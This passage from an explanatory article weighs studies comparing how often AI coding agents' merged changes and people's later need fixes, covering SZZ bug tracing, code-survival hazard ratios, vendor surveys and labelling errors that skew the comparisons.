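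Fixes written by people are therefore more likely to be missing from the data. People wrote 89% of the known fixes to human merges and only 27% of those to agent merges, so the missing fixes lower the human rate more. For example, if the dataset contained all the agents' fixes but only half of the people's, adding the missing ones would raise the rates to about 4.7% for agent merges and 4.4% for human merges, nearly closing the gap. Nobody has published the true share of missing fixes.

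Also, a verified fix may complete a new feature that never worked, as with the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain, rather than repair a regression.

He and colleagues avoided the same sampling problem because they had the company's own pull request records. They checked what developers did in the 7 and 14 days after merging a change labelled as AI-written. If AI-written changes were unusually faulty, bug fixes should follow them more often than new features do. The difference was only 0.3 percentage points over 7 days and 0.6 over 14, and either could easily be chance. Any rise in fixes after AI-labelled changes therefore roughly matched the rise in feature work, as one would expect if developers were doing more of everything.

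The link between the two changes is loose, since it requires only the same author and the same repository. It also excludes fixes that are made by a colleague or take three weeks. Over the whole study, bug-fix pull requests per developer also rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 2.1 times for feature work. He and colleagues had no issue records, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new bugs or a backlog of old ones that faster tools helped developers clear.

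### Tracing a fix back to its cause

SZZ works in the opposite direction. It starts with every bug fix in a project and traces the code that needed fixing back to whoever wrote it, however long ago.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, matched by repository and period. They identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bug", "fail" and "resolve", then used a standard tool to trace each fix to the change that introduced the bug. They divided the time between an agent's first and latest pull request in a project into four equal stages. In every stage, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's contained a change that later needed fixing. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, where it was still negligible in size.

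The agents' share also fell between the second and third stages. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned to handle agents' code, or that the agents had improved. A simpler explanation is that later changes had less time to cause problems. Data collection ended in November 2025, so the figures exclude any bug that hadn't been fixed by then.

SZZ makes so many mistakes that a real difference could look small. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which their tool found 67% of the changes that had introduced bugs, while only 39% of the changes it flagged had really done so. Suppose people introduce bugs in 150 of every 1,000 pull requests and agents in 100. If the tool has those error rates for people's work, and raises false alarms on innocent changes equally often in both groups, it gives these results:

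| | Pull requests that introduced a bug | Pull requests that SZZ flags |
|---|---|---|
| People | 150 of 1,000 | 258 of 1,000 |
| Agents | 100 of 1,000 | 233 of 1,000 |

Agents introduce a third fewer bugs in this example, but the tool flags only about a tenth fewer of their pull requests. It would also understate the difference if agents introduced more bugs than people. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents are much worse than people, but it can't establish that they are equally safe.

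Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler version on a much larger scale. For each bug fix by a person, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file, then computed:

ratio = share of people's fixes that directly follow an agent's commit ÷ agent's share of all commits

Bug fixes followed agents' commits less often than expected from the agents' share of all commits. The ratio of actual to expected fixes was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits and they had no special connection with bugs, about 30% of the fixes would follow one of them, and the ratio would be about 1.

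Khosravani and Mockus warn that this is the weakest of their quality measures. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from their data, so the commit that appears to precede a fix often isn't the one that actually did. They compared their shortcut with ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person was responsible. That check can't reveal faults that began in another file, because both methods use only the repaired file.

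Another problem is that the formula counts only fixes made by people. In the AIDev data, the agent that wrote a faulty change also opened about 70% of the verified fixes to it. If agents fix their own faulty changes as often in these projects, the formula leaves out most of the repairs to their code and makes them look better than they are.

### How the measure changes the verdict

Another approach is to follow each new line of code and see how soon somebody changes it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) did this in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* for 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. To find out why earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions, they repeated the analysis in 88 defensible ways.

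The result is a *hazard ratio*, which compares the chance that somebody changes an agent's line of code at a given moment with the chance for a person's line. A ratio below 1 means that agents' code lasts longer than people's before somebody changes it, and a ratio above 1 means the opposite.

For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined, the ratio is 0.76 when pull requests are weighted equally and 0.80 when lines are. The number varies with the method, but the direction of the result is the same in almost every version of the analysis. Most of this code came from Copilot, so the result is weaker evidence about the other three agents.

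Devin's result depends on how the code is counted and on the statistical assumptions. Its ratio is 0.95 if every pull request counts equally, 1.06 if every line does, and 1.24 if every block of neighbouring lines does. Rahman and colleagues also compared Devin's code with people's across all repositories in 22 ways. When they treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses showed that Devin's code changed sooner. But one commit can rewrite thousands of lines, so the lines are not independent. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

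Two of the other choices show how easily a study can go wrong:

- *Copied and generated files.* About 34% of people's lines were in files copied from other projects or written by a tool, compared with under 4% of agents' lines. Such files change all at once when somebody updates them. With these files left out, people's lines changed in 30.1% of cases. With them included, the figure was 50.3%, while the agents' stayed at about 23%.
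- *Keywords.* The researchers' earlier classifier could search for parts of words. It then took "auth", a sign of security work, from the phrase "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commit messages. As a result, 29.7% of the changes to agents' code looked like preventive maintenance, compared with 18.8% for people's.

The keyword problem also affects SZZ, because most studies use keywords to find the bug fixes it starts from. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with human judgements of why developers changed the code. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the keywords scored 0.38 and language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people judging the same commits. Rahman and colleagues also re-ran five published study designs on their own data, and a single change of method altered the result of each.

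Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, find instead that agents' code doesn't last as long as people's. Among new functions and classes in the AIDev dataset, later changes removed 7.33% of those written by agents, after a median of 3 days, and 4.10% of those written by people, after a median of 34 days. Pham and Ghaleb attribute some of the difference to agents doing more work on tests and documentation, where code changes quickly.

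The missing human pull requests may be a bigger reason. Pham and Ghaleb also report that later pull requests changed only 3.36% of the files people had added. That is hard to reconcile with the line-by-line data, in which 9.6% of people's lines were changed within two weeks of the merge. Their study probably left out most of the later changes to people's files.

These survival figures don't measure defect rates. People change good code to add features, and the faulty line in `users.py` would count as long-lived code until someone noticed the missing invoices.

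### Surveys and incidents

Surveys can cover the damage directly, but they rely on what managers remember and believe. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had suffered an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging software and benefits if companies worry about bugs.

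Even if the 81% figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of how risky each change is. A company that merges 1,000 AI-assisted changes a month merges 6,000 in six months. If one in 3,600 changes caused an incident, the company would have about an 81% chance of at least one incident in that time. The published figures also include no comparison with incidents linked to code that people wrote.

Respondents may differ in what they count as a link between AI and an outage. Some may mean that an agent's edit caused the outage, and others only that a developer used an AI tool somewhere in the same project. Mark Williamson, Undo's technology chief, told Stokel-Walker that with AI-written code "There's definitely going to be bugs", but the same is true of code written by people.

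Ferdous and colleagues also cite a figure from CodeRabbit, another company with a commercial interest in the result, since it sells automated code review. CodeRabbit reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code across 470 open-source pull requests. These issues were flagged in review and did not necessarily reach users as faults.

An account of a defect from the people who run the software is much stronger evidence if it identifies the edit responsible. Sumner's list of regressions in the Bun port does this by showing how the Rust code differed from the Zig original and what went wrong. Such accounts show how edits cause damage, but they can't be used to calculate a defect rate, because nobody publishes a matching list of the edits that caused no trouble.

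### Agents and people do different work

People choose which jobs to give an agent, so a difference in outcomes between agents and people may come from the kind of work each does. According to Pham and Ghaleb, 12.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev dealt with documentation and 7.2% with tests. Neither was among the four most common tasks in people's pull requests, which included routine chores (13.3%) and changes to the build system (9.6%). Rewriting a help page can't break working code, so a large share of documentation work lowers an agent's apparent defect rate.

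The mix of work also depends on whether a study samples an agent's pull requests or the commits it makes directly. Khosravani and Mockus applied the same classification to both for Devin. New features made up 45% of its pull requests and 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% and 46%, respectively.

The age of the code could also matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and could have been due to chance. If AI-written changes are concentrated in newer code, that code probably has fewer old callers for them to break.

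Comparing agents and people on the same type of task removes some of these differences. When Ferdous and colleagues did this, the ranking of agents and people reversed in three of the five task types. But a label such as "refactoring" covers both renaming a variable and reorganising a library, and people may keep the harder tasks of each type for themselves.

### Review before and after the merge

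Most of these measures start with merged changes, so they reflect both the agents' work and their reviewers' decisions. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, projects merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of people's. If maintainers reject the worst work, as METR's reviewers did with many patches that had passed their tests, the defect rate in merged changes understates the rate in everything the agent submits. An organisation that lets agents merge without review shouldn't expect the same rates.

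Review also affects how many faults people find later. If weak review means that fewer people read and understand the code, a project can have more faults but record fewer of them.

Across all the agents' merges, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that those that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But within a single repository, a pull request with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes tend to attract more comments, need more attempts and still contain more mistakes, so review probably doesn't cause the faults.

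### Unlabelled AI use

All these comparisons also depend on knowing who wrote the code, and many agents leave no mark. Khosravani and Mockus found settings files for the Cursor editor in 28,909 projects at the end of 2024 but could not attribute a single commit to it. They say adoption studies usually identify an agent's commits by searching for its bot account. For Claude Code, that search found only 3.3% of the commits they identified by combining methods, and even the combined count is a minimum.

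The "human" group in these studies therefore contains AI-written code. If a fraction *u* of that group is really by agents, and this hidden work is as reliable as the labelled work, then:

measured gap = (1 − *u*) × true gap

Suppose 4% of agents' changes and 2% of people's cause a fault. If half of the supposedly human changes came from agents, the human group's measured rate would be 3%, and the gap would shrink from two percentage points to one. In practice the distortion could be larger or smaller, because developers who accept a few suggestions from a code editor and commit the result themselves may check it more closely than those who hand over the whole task.

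Labels also sometimes attribute people's work to agents. In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. People had made the substantive changes in 6.2% of them, and both people and agents had contributed in another 21.8%.

Better labels would help, but in some places there is less and less non-AI code to compare with. By the end of the company study in April 2026, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label. The remaining 10% are probably unusual, since their developers had unlimited access to AI and some reason not to use it.
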